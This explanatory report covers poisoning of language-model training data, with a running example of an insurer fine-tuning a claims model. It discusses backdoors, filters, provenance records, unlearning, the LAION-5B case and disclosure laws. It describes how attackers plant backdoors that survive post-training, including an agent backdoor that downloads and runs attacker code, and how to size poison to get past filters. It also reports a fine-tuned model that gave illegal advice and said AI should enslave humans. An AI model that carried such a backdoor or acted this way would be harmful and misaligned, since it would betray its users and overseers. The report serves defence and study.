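Hardware can show which 20,000 claims went into the insurer's model, but not whether someone tampered with them beforehand. Data poisoning means planting material in training data to change what a model learns. An attacker could poison the claims, which the insurer controls, or the developer's pretraining data. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, and it uses a huge collection of mostly public text.

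### Where someone can change the data

| Stage | Who could tamper | How |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | Anyone who can publish or comment | Posts text where crawlers will collect it |
| Lists of links | Whoever buys an expired domain | Replaces the content behind a link that a dataset already includes |
| Copies of editable sites | Any editor | Changes a page just before the site makes its copy |
| Labels and model answers | Staff and outside contractors | Write false ones |
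| User feedback | Users | Praise bad answers |
| Synthetic data | Whoever poisoned the source text or the model that rewrites it | Lets the rewriting carry the poison along |
| Storage and preparation | Employees and intruders | Edit the files or the scripts that process them |

Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the content separately, so anyone who buys an expired domain on the list can change what developers download from it. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance with CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK, says that about $1,000 often buys enough expired domains to poison such a dataset. For one image dataset, $60 could be enough.

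Timed edits work against sites like Wikipedia, which publishes a copy of its content twice a month on a known schedule. An attacker can insert a falsehood shortly before the copy, which will keep it even if volunteers correct the live page within the hour. The guidance cites an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way.

Most pretraining text comes from ordinary web pages, where an attacker can't be sure that planted text will reach the model. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for comments on web pages. They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on, and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then replaced real comments with planted ones in their own copies of the pages and ran these through a developer's published preparation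 software. The planted text survived conversion to plain text 71.9% of the time, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the filters for length, repetition, language and quality:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

A random page therefore has about a 0.13% chance of carrying planted text into the training data. An attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents. Most of those pages have no comments, so an attacker who skipped them would need only about 6,300, provided the crawler visited every one.

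Pages with their original comments passed the filters only slightly more often than poisoned pages, 7.2% of the time, so the filters weren't detecting the poison. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live sites, where spam protection might stop many comments, and they tested only one developer's filters. They also found that planting text in online ads wouldn't work, because the page the crawler saves doesn't include the ad's text.

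Developers also use models to rewrite web text into synthetic training data. In the same study, rewriting removed planted nonsense but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims, presumably because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning.

The insurer faces this problem too, since customers wrote much of the text in its 20,000 claims. Suppose a group of fraudsters files a few dozen small, honest claims that all contain the same odd phrase. The insurer rightly approves them, and a model trained on those decisions may learn to approve claims that contain the phrase. Reviewing the decisions wouldn't reveal the attack, because they were all correct.

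### How many documents it takes

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) showed in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of planted documents matters more than their percentage of the training data. Researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage, such as 0.1%, which would make large models hard to poison because they train on so much text. The work came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

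They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. The standard amount of text was 20 tokens per weight, so the largest models were trained on 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the smallest. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents at random positions in each model's data to train it to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared.

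The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Souly and colleagues measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output and counted an increase of 50 as a success. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every size. Those documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest.

A likely reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the extra clean text. The clean text also never contains the trigger, so adding more of it doesn't contradict what the model learns from the planted documents.

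Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. For a given number of poisoned examples, raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's API. The insurer therefore can't protect its model by adding another 20,000 honest claims.

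These results have limits. Making a model output gibberish is useful for sabotage but not for fraud, and a more complicated behaviour may require more poisoned documents. The largest model tested was small by current standards. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor survives post-training, the later stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant or agent. In a separate experiment, they gave a model with 6.9 billion weights a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. Further training on clean text slowly weakened this backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned examples had been distributed. They tried only three distributions, too few to explain why the rate varied.

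### A backdoor that survives clean post-training

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested both open questions in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, using a more harmful behaviour and a full course of post-training. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from an attacker's web address.

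They compared two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent reads. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name. Such paths occur naturally on that company's computers, so the attacker wouldn't have to plant anything after training. This table gives the share of about 1,000 test tasks on which the finished agent issued the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts:

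| Model size | Company name in a file path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion weights | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion weights | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The success rate for a single attempt is lower. Hu and colleagues justify counting 32 attempts by arguing that a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once.

Post-training barely weakened the file-path backdoor. In the largest model, the attack succeeded 92.0% of the time after the first stage of post-training, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. Without the trigger, the poisoned models issued the command in at most 0.06% of samples, and they scored as well as clean models on ordinary benchmarks.

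The poison was also hard to spot. Documents that stated the planted rule in ordinary prose worked much better than imitation conversations in which an agent followed the rule. Hu and colleagues suggest that the prose gives the model a belief, and that clean post-training doesn't correct this belief because it only teaches the agent how to use its tools.

This attack needed far more material than the gibberish backdoor. The full rate, 0.1% of the data, was about 500,000 documents, judging by the paper's other figures. When Hu and colleagues cut that to 2,500, the largest model issued the command on 1.4% of tasks with the rare string, compared with 20.0% in the matching run at the full rate. These were single runs, and a run with 20 times as many documents scored only 0.8%, so the low figures are partly noise. Still, 250 documents may not be enough for every kind of backdoor.

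Poison without a trigger seems to fade more easily. Graf and colleagues planted text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault, in the training data of models with up to 1.3 billion weights. With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, the largest model preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of test pairs, against 52.5% for a clean model. After instruction training on clean data, the figures fell to 54.0% and 51.3%. The larger models lost more of the effect, whereas in Hu and colleagues' experiments the larger models were more vulnerable. The two studies used different data, training and measures, so it isn't clear whether the trigger explains the difference.

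### Attempts to poison public data

All of these were controlled experiments. People have also tried to influence models by publishing material on the open web, but there is much less evidence about the results.

The Pravda network, a collection of pro-Kremlin websites, published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to an American Sunlight Project estimate cited in Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Researchers from the project argue in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* that the network doesn't need human readers because it can wait for automated programs to collect its articles.

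In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers to relevant questions. A later academic study put 13 prompts to four chatbots from two cities and found that only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites (University of Technology Sydney [UTS], 2025). The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap. Neither audit shows what the models learned in training, because chatbots also search the web while they answer. An operator can block a site from those searches immediately, but removing what a model has learned takes more training.

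*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council research group DFRLab, looked at the training data instead. It found that Common Crawl held 37 pages from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab couldn't test whether a model had learned from them, because the training data for its test model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, ends in December 2023, before most of the articles existed.

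DFRLab tested the model on older material by giving it the opening of an article and checking whether it continued with the original text. The model reproduced a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. But the model couldn't reproduce anything from Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, even though the archive held nearly 10,000 pages from one of its sites. Many sites in Glassbridge, a pro-China network, were archived without their text because it loads only when a browser runs the page's scripts.

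A document's presence in a public archive is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anything from it. Even the RT result shows only that the model memorized the article. Somebody would have to ask the model ordinary questions on the subject to find out whether the article changed the model's answers.

Poison Fountain, launched in January 2026, is a protest against AI. SC Media reports that it asks website owners to add links that lead crawlers to computer code with subtle logical errors. Its members work for major US AI companies, according to a source quoted by The Register, as relayed by Futurism. It is not known whether any model has learned the errors.

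The 250-document result doesn't mean that Poison Fountain will succeed. A backdoor's trigger appears nowhere in the clean data, so no clean examples counteract it, but faulty code would be vastly outnumbered by working code. Lowering a model's general ability would probably require corrupting a sizeable share of its training examples. Propaganda is more likely to work on obscure subjects, where few other pages contradict it.

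TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* suggests that specialized systems in hospitals and banks are easier targets than the big chatbots, because they often use narrower datasets and fewer checks. The insurer's claims model is a specialized system of this kind.

### What a filter lets through

Suppose 250 of a developer's billion documents are poisoned, and a filter detects 90% of poisoned documents but also flags 0.1% of clean ones. The filter removes 225 poisoned documents and leaves 25. It also removes about a million clean documents, so only about one in 4,400 of the removed documents is poisoned.

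A developer can tolerate the million false alarms because it can discard flagged documents without investigating them, and a million documents are only 0.1% of the collection. With a flagged model, somebody has to investigate before accusing its maker. The developer could even accept ten times as many false alarms in return for better detection. The loss becomes serious if the filter mostly removes one kind of text, such as everything in a minor language.

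The remaining 25 documents are fewer than the 100 that failed in Souly and colleagues' experiments. But an attacker who expects the filter can plant 2,500 documents so that 250 get through. If the developer improves detection to 99%, the attacker has to plant 25,000. In general, an attacker who needs n documents to survive a filter with detection rate d has to plant n / (1 − d).

A filter's 90% detection rate is an average over the attacks used to test it. Real poisoned documents may all resemble one another, in which case the filter could catch nearly all of them or nearly none. An attacker can find out which by running published filters on the documents before posting them.

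### Choosing and protecting the sources

Because filters miss some tampered material, it is better to limit how much doubtful material is admitted. The joint guidance recommends authoritative sources and advises organizations that can't vet web-crawled data not to use it. This advice is practical for the insurer's own fine-tuning, but few developers could train a large language model without web data.

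For web data, the guidance suggests accepting an item only if it appears on many different sites. This helps against a single dishonest site but not against a network of sites under one operator, such as Pravda. Graf and colleagues propose treating comments separately from the main text of a page, or removing them. This would close the route they studied, but useful discussions would be lost.

If the curator of a list of links records a hash of each file, a developer can reject any file that has changed since, including files on domains with a new owner. This is less useful for ordinary web pages, which often change for good reasons, so a changed hash is weak evidence of tampering. Hashes don't protect against timed edits, because the false text is already in the copy when somebody hashes it. For these, the guidance advises sites to copy their pages in random order or to hold back new edits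 until someone has reviewed them.

The guidance recommends that anyone who changes stored data sign the change, and that the signed versions go into a database that nobody can rewrite without detection. If the database fails its check at the start of a training run, the run should stop. The insurer should also prevent the engineers who run training from editing the claims. An alarm for mass edits isn't enough, because Semgrep's researcher needed only ten poisoned examples to plant a flaw in a coding model.

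If the number of poisoned examples matters most, the insurer should also limit how many examples come from any one person. It could use at most three claims per customer and cap each staff member's share of the decisions. Fraudsters could get around this by using many customers' names, but that would make the attack harder.

Deduplication removes repeated documents, which keeps a text from gaining influence through repetition alone, as the much-archived RT article may have done. It helps little against comments, and it made no difference in Graf and colleagues' simulation, because two different pages with the same comment are still different documents.

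The guidance, published in May 2025, also recommends adding clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned samples. That advice now looks unreliable, because Souly and colleagues published results five months later in which a larger dataset did not prevent a backdoor. Continued training on clean data may still weaken one.

The insurer depends on the developer to keep tampered material out of the base model's training data. The guidance says buyers should ask for a certificate that the training data contained no known compromised material. A developer that never looked for compromised material could honestly sign such a certificate, so the insurer should also ask how the developer filtered its data and tested the filters.

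### Filters for fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning datasets are small enough for slower and more thorough filters. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, calculate how training on each example would change part of the model's weights. A clean example mostly pushes the weights in a few directions. A poisoned one has to teach both the task and the trigger, which spreads the change over more directions. The score measures this spread:

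H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₖ log pₖ) / log k

Here k is the number of directions, normally 16, and each p is one direction's share of the total change. With four directions, shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give a score of 0.12, and equal shares give 1. The filter removes examples with high scores.

In tests on four question-answering datasets and four kinds of attack, GradSentry found every poisoned example. It also did so against an attack that Zhao and colleagues designed to evade it. On the hardest dataset, more than 40% of the examples it removed were clean. When the data contained no poison, it still discarded 2.8% of the examples on average and 10.6% in the worst case. At those rates, the insurer would lose about 570 to 2,100 good claims. If those were mostly unusual claims, the model would get worse at the cases where it needs examples.

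The filter takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example on a model with 7 billion weights. The insurer's model is ten times larger, so checking 20,000 claims might take up to three hours, which is acceptable for a job that runs once.

However, the perfect detection rate may not apply to claims. Every attack in the main tests made the model add the same sentence inviting the user to click a malicious link. A poisoned claim might only train the model to answer "approve", which is also the right answer to thousands of honest claims. Poisoned examples also made up at least 1% of the data in every test, which would be 200 claims in a set of 20,000, and a real attacker might use far fewer.

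*SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for image datasets that targets poisoning attacks in which every label is correct. An investigator first confirms a few examples as clean or poisoned, and the filter then removes any image that resembles the poisoned examples more than the clean ones. Given 20 clean and two poisoned examples, it found an average of at least 480 of 500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small pictures. Between a third and a half of the images it removed were clean, but it removed no more than 2% of the dataset.

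On a harder dataset, SAGE found only about half of the poisoned images, but that was enough to cut the attack's success rate from 30% to 10%. Against four backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, it reduced success from around 90% to between 13% and 46%. Nobody has shown that it works on text, but the approach suggests that if the insurer finds two poisoned claims, it should keep them and search the rest of the dataset for similar ones. It should also compare them with clean claims of every type, because SAGE wrongly removed about ten times as many clean images when its clean examples didn't cover the classes evenly.

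### Small trial runs

A developer can also train a small model on part of the data and test it before the full run. This catches mistakes such as corrupted files but is a poor test for poison. A 1% sample of a dataset with 250 poisoned documents contains only two or three of them, too few to have any effect. Training a smaller model on all the data would include every poisoned document but could still understate the danger. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the file-path backdoor worked on 13.1% of tasks in the smallest model and 92.7% in the largest.

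Trial runs are more useful to the insurer, which can afford to fine-tune the full-sized model several times. If it distrusts one source, such as the claims handled by a particular branch, it can train one model with those claims and one without, then give both the same test cases. If the models' decisions differ, the insurer has reason to read that branch's claims closely. Matching decisions don't prove that the claims are free of tampering, since the test cases may lack the trigger.

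## Recording where data came from, and removing it

If a trial run casts doubt on one branch's claims, the insurer has to find those claims in its training file, and then every model it trained on them. Both steps require a record of what went into the file. The insurer needs the same record when a customer asks it to erase her data, or when a regulator asks where the data came from.

### What a dataset record holds

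Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed a standard form for such records in *Datasheets for Datasets*. The form covers a dataset's contents, how people collected it, its intended uses and its licence. To support removal, the record also needs a hash of the exact version and a list of the models trained on it. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that an outside source can change its format or cleaning rules without notice, so the record should also describe the source as it was on the day of collection. Tools such as DVC and lakeFS give each version of a dataset a permanent reference that engineers can record with each training run.

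For the insurer's claims, the record might look like this, with invented values:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name and version | Household claims, version 3 |
| Size | 20,000 claims, one per row |
| Source | The insurer's own claims system, all 14 branches |
| Dates | Claims decided from January 2022 to June 2025; extracted on 4 May 2026 |
| Licence | None needed for the insurer's own text; outside surveyors' reports left out |
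| Legal basis | Legitimate interests, assessment signed on 20 April 2026; original purpose was settling claims |
| Personal data | Names, addresses and bank details replaced with codes; free text may still contain some names |
| Labels | Pay, refuse or refer, as decided by staff; handler's code kept for each claim |
| Processing | At most three claims per customer; duplicates removed; script version 2.4 |
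| Version hash | 5e0b… |
| Models trained on it | Claims model 1.0 (91c4…), in use; trial model without branch 7 (d27a…), on the test server |
| Removals | Claim 8,114, erased on 2 September 2026; model 1.0 not yet retrained |

The trial model was trained on the same customers' data, though it is easy to forget because it never handled a real claim. Finding a particular customer's rows also requires a key, stored separately, that matches the codes to the names they replaced.

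Once the insurer erases claim 8,114, the archived file no longer matches the hash in the signed build record, and an auditor can't confirm what the model was trained on. The insurer can avoid this by hashing each claim separately with its own random number and signing the list of hashes. When it erases a claim, it also erases that claim's random number and keeps only the hash. The auditor can still check the other 19,999 claims. The random number is needed because otherwise anyone who guessed the text of the erased claim could confirm the guess from its hash.

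### How good real records are

Public datasets rarely come with a record this complete. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) traced datasets on Hugging Face through the models trained on them to applications on GitHub. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache-2.0 allow almost any use as long as the licence text and copyright notice stay with the work. Of 1,015 datasets labelled with such licences, 96.5% lacked the licence text and only 2.3% had both the text and a copyright notice. Of the applications, 74.2% had both.

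Existing notices tend to get lost. Among models trained on datasets with complete licence documents, 27.59% kept the dataset's notice. Jewitt and colleagues argue that reuse without these documents may fall outside the licence and expose the user to a copyright claim. A publisher who chose the label "MIT" probably meant to give permission, so a lawsuit from that publisher is a less immediate danger than having no proof if somebody else claims the data.

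These figures probably make the field look better than it is, because an audit of this kind can only follow models that name their training data. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) reports that only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face do. Popular datasets are also much more likely to be documented. An earlier study cited in *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) examined 7,433 dataset cards and found documentation for 86% of the 100 most downloaded datasets, but only 7.9% of those with no downloads.

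A dataset's documentation can be wrong even when it passes the usual checks. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) reports that the paper on one dataset, TukaBench, describes 986 items in Hausa, while the published release has 300 because its makers never uploaded two components. The citation works, the repository exists and the dataset card displays properly, so someone has to open the file and count the rows to find the discrepancy.

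### LAION-5B

LAION, a German non-profit, released LAION-5B in 2022 for training image models. It is a list of 5.85 billion captioned links to images, and each user had to download the images separately. Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image generator, was trained on parts of the list.

In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the list included links to child sexual abuse material. Its researcher David Thiel took entries that LAION's own software had scored as probably unsafe and submitted them to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares images with known illegal ones. Unlike ordinary hashes, PhotoDNA's fingerprints still match after an image is resized or slightly edited. Thiel then searched for entries similar to the matches, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection verified results. The search produced 3,226 suspected entries, of which outside organizations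 confirmed 1,008. The true number was probably higher, since many links no longer worked and PhotoDNA detects only images that somebody has reported before.

LAION withdrew the dataset the same week. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion entries. It had used lists from child protection organizations to remove 2,236 links (about one entry in 2.6 million), including Stanford's 1,008. Anyone who still had the old version could compare it with the new one and delete the images whose links had been removed.

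Removing images cleaned the datasets of people who chose to do it, but not the models already trained on them. Cesarano and Monperrus say that nobody could list all the image generators derived from LAION-5B. The dataset is a list of links to images, and LAION had no register of who had downloaded it. Two developers who used it a year apart got different images because some links had died in between, so even a developer who admitted using LAION-5B might not know whether a particular image was included. Thousands of people had also fine-tuned or merged Stable Diffusion without using the dataset themselves. A lineage test can link those models to Stable Diffusion, but it can't show that an unrelated model learned from the same images.

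Stanford recommended in a report that people stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 unless they had added safeguards. Eight months later, in August 2024, the company Runway removed its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, but it could not remove the copies on other people's computers.

### Removing a record from a model

Deleting a claim from storage doesn't change a model already trained on it. Training on the claim shifted the model's weights slightly, and training on later claims shifted the same weights again. Each weight combines the effects of many claims, so the effect of one can't be separated out and subtracted.

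Retraining without the record is the only method that removes its influence by construction, provided no duplicate remains elsewhere in the data. This is very expensive for a developer. Meta reported using 7 million GPU-hours to train the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, which would cost about $14 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Retraining is much easier for the insurer, which can return to the original base model and repeat only the fine-tuning. It could erase claims from storage as deletion requests arrive and retrain once a month.

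Training on separate shards reduces the work. Bourtoule and colleagues described this in *Machine Unlearning* (2021): split the data into parts, train one model on each and combine their answers by vote. Removing a record then means retraining only one of the models. With ten shards of 2,000 claims, a single request costs a tenth of the full job. The saving shrinks quickly when requests arrive together. If k requests fall at random across S shards, the expected number of shards to retrain is

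S × (1 − (1 − 1/S)^k)

For ten requests and ten shards, this is about 6.5. Bourtoule and colleagues measured a speed-up of 4.63 times on a set of shopping records but only 1.36 times on ImageNet, a large image collection. Each model is also trained on less data, which would hurt the insurer most on rare types of claim. Sharding by branch would be more useful to the insurer than sharding at random, since all of a distrusted branch's claims would then be in one shard.

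Approximate unlearning changes the finished model instead. A common form continues training with two goals: make the model worse at predicting the records to be forgotten, and keep it good at everything else. In simplified form, the training minimizes

L(keep) − λ × L(forget)

where L is the prediction error on each set of records and λ sets how strongly to push. This takes a tiny fraction of the computing that full retraining does, and the model usually stops reproducing the records when somebody asks for them directly.

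Models often recover information that unlearning was supposed to remove. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger took models that had supposedly forgotten a set of facts and fine-tuned them on some of those facts. They then tested the models on the other facts, which could not be inferred from the first group. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy, so most of the information was still in the weights after unlearning.

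Compressing a model can unintentionally undo unlearning. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025) that, with unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities, models kept an average of 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge at full precision and 83% after quantization to 4 bits. To preserve those abilities, the methods changed the weights very little, and quantization can erase such small changes. For example, if unlearning moves a weight from 0.141 to 0.137, a 4-bit file with a scale of 0.02 stores both values as 7, which stands for 0.14. The developer of the insurer's base model could have removed someone's data in good faith, and whoever compressed the model could have unknowingly restored it.

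Approximate unlearning is therefore a reasonable way to make a model less likely to repeat something, but it is weak evidence of deletion. A developer that relies on it should test the compressed versions that people will run, and test them again after further fine-tuning.

Whether the insurer must retrain for every erased claim is legally unsettled. European data protection authorities said in a joint opinion in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous, and that its anonymity depends on how likely someone is to extract the data. The insurer's model may have memorized names from the free text, so the cautious course is to assume that the right to erasure applies to the weights.

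### Orders to delete a model

Regulators can also require a company to destroy the model. The US Federal Trade Commission did this in its 2021 case against Everalbum, whose Ever app stored people's photos. According to the commission, Everalbum had used customers' photos to develop facial recognition software without proper consent, and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. The settlement required it to delete those photos, the numerical descriptions of faces computed from them, and any models or algorithms developed with users' photos. Deleting only the photos would have let the company keep the software it had built from them.

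A 2023 order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which had used facial recognition to look for shoplifters, went further. It required Rite Aid to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and to direct third parties to do the same. The European authorities' 2024 opinion also lists erasing the model among the measures a regulator can impose.

A company can carry out such an order only if it knows which models were trained on the data and who has copies of those models. The insurer's record lists the models in its "models trained on it" row. An order covering version 3 of its claims file would require the insurer to delete two models and do a new round of fine-tuning. A developer that had published its weights could delete its own copy but could do little about copies held by others.

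### What the law makes public

Three sets of rules on training data matter most here. This is how they stand in December 2026:

| | EU, high-risk systems | EU, general-purpose models | California, AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Manage data quality, origin and bias, and document it | Publish a summary of training content | Publish a high-level summary of datasets |
| What the public sees | Almost nothing about the training data | Types and sources of data, large public datasets, most-scraped domains | Twelve topics, including sources, size, dates and personal data |
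| What stays private | The technical documentation, which goes to authorities and assessors | Individual works, most domains, detail on licensed data | Individual works |
| Status | Applies from 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 inside regulated products | In force; enforcement began on 2 August 2026 | In force; appeal pending |

The first column is Article 10 of the EU AI Act, which requires the training, validation and testing data of a high-risk system to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The provider must also document where the data came from and, for personal data, why it was originally collected. Lawmakers postponed the original dates in July, and Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the new ones.

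The European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), keeps the quality criteria. It also lets more organisations use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to find and correct bias. Previously only providers of high-risk systems could do this, but now deployers and providers of other systems can too, where strictly necessary and under strict safeguards. This could help the insurer check whether its model wrongly refuses certain groups. The high-risk duties probably don't apply to the insurer, because the Act's list covers pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance, not household claims.

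The second column covers general-purpose models, including open-weight ones. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says providers must fill in a mandatory template with the names of their crawlers, the collection period and the top 10% of the domains they scraped. Small companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The template also asks about user data and synthetic data. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

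A summary for a modified model has to cover only the data used for the modification. The insurer almost certainly doesn't have to produce one, because under the Commission's guidelines a modifier normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

Compliance has been poor so far. Days after enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) graded 38 of the summaries the lab had found, mostly C for transparency and C- to D for usefulness. The grades are the lab's own judgments, but some of the gaps are matters of fact. No provider named the websites it crawls, although the template asks for domains. Most providers said they used Common Crawl but didn't say which version, which matters because the Pravda network's presence in the archive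 has grown rapidly. Among Chinese developers, the lab found a summary only from MiniMax, so an insurer that builds on Alibaba's Qwen may have no summary to consult.

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that more than 30 companies without detailed summaries of their training data received one. The Commission won't audit the content of training data, according to an earlier Mondaq article, but it can act on complaints.

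California's law, AB 2013, has applied since 1 January 2026 and covers systems released since 2022. The State of California's *Civil Code section 3111* lists the twelve topics a disclosure must address, including whether the data contains copyrighted works, whether the developer bought or licensed it, and whether and why the developer cleaned it. The law exempts systems used only for security or for flying aircraft, and military systems available only to federal bodies. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, notes that the law contains no penalty of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through its unfair competition law. OpenAI's disclosure names broad groups, such as public material, partners' data and synthetic data. Such a summary could show an illustrator where to start looking, but not whether a particular drawing was in the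 data.

### Accountability, trade secrets and security

Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI, sued California over the law in December 2025. It argues that the state is forcing it to speak, that the law is too vague, and that publishing its data sources would destroy trade secrets. Training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to the complaint quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). California replies that it asks only for high-level descriptions and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to reveal.

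On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. In extracts published in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he finds it hard to believe that no consumer could use information about training data. But he also sees a "distinct possibility" that xAI will win, since evidence may yet show that high-level summaries are of little use to consumers. The appeals court heard the case on 18 November, and Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reports that the judges appeared sceptical of xAI. The court had published no decision by 28 November.

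The appeal judges must decide how strictly to test a law that compels a company to publish facts about its product. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that the strict test xAI wants could endanger other disclosure laws, including the safety reporting laws in California and New York.

Supporters of disclosure disagree about how much is enough. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a free speech organization's brief supporting California, argues that the companies now control what the public can learn about their systems, and that transparency laws can break that control. The European Federation of Journalists' *European Commission caves in to Big Tech to the detriment of authors* objects that the EU template is too weak because authors need to know whose work a company used. California's legislature considered requiring a "description of each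 dataset". The law firm ECJ says the legislature settled for a high-level summary partly because a developer's choice of datasets may itself be proprietary.

xAI's argument is more convincing for a complete list of sources than for what either law requires. A rival could learn a good deal from a full list with proportions, but very little from the statement that a company trained on public web pages. The Accountability Lab's findings also weaken the case that summaries are ruinous, since most of those published so far give competitors almost nothing to copy.

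There are also security reasons to keep some details secret. An attacker could use a complete list of scraped domains to find expired ones to buy, and could test poisoned documents against an exact description of a filter. Listing only the most-scraped domains is less risky, because large sites seldom let their names expire. Naming the Common Crawl version reveals nothing an attacker could still change. Developers could publish the most-scraped domains and the Common Crawl version, and give the full list, the hashes and the filters to an auditor under a duty of confidence.

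The insurer would benefit from something in between. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on them more documentation than the public gets, but it exempts open-source models unless they are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. If the insurer's base model is exempt, the public summary may be all it can demand. The insurer should save a dated copy, because providers update these summaries and it needs the version that described the model it downloaded.

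## Re-approving a model after it has been changed

An insurer that erases claims on request and retrains its model monthly produces twelve new models a year. The original approval covers none of them, because it was based on tests of one set of files in one configuration.

The approval should list exactly what it covers: the hashes of the weights, tokenizer and chat template, the agent's instructions and tools, the generation settings and the version of the serving software. Any of these changes ends it:

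- Fine-tuning, even a repeat of the last run with a few claims removed.
- A new adapter, which is a small set of extra weights that engineers train while the original weights stay fixed. LoRA is the usual method. The base model's files still match their hashes, so a check of those files alone misses the change.
- Merging with another model.
- Compression, or a different compression of the same model.
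- A new chat template.
- An update by the provider of a hosted model.

All of these changes can cause fine-tuning drift, even those that involve no training. Several experiments show that narrow changes can have much broader effects, so the insurer may need to retest more than the part it changed.

### Bad code and broad misbehaviour

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no warning about it. The model then wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new requests. It also began to answer questions unrelated to code by giving illegal advice and saying that AI should enslave humans. On eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned in this way, compared with none from the original GPT-4o.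 For the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. The researchers call the effect emergent misalignment.

The researchers trained three control models, and none showed the same behavior. One was trained on secure code and another on examples of complying with harmful requests. The third was trained on the same insecure code, but in its examples the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class, so the code alone can't explain the effect. The researchers suspect that the model picks up the apparent intent of an assistant that gives flawed code to an unsuspecting user.

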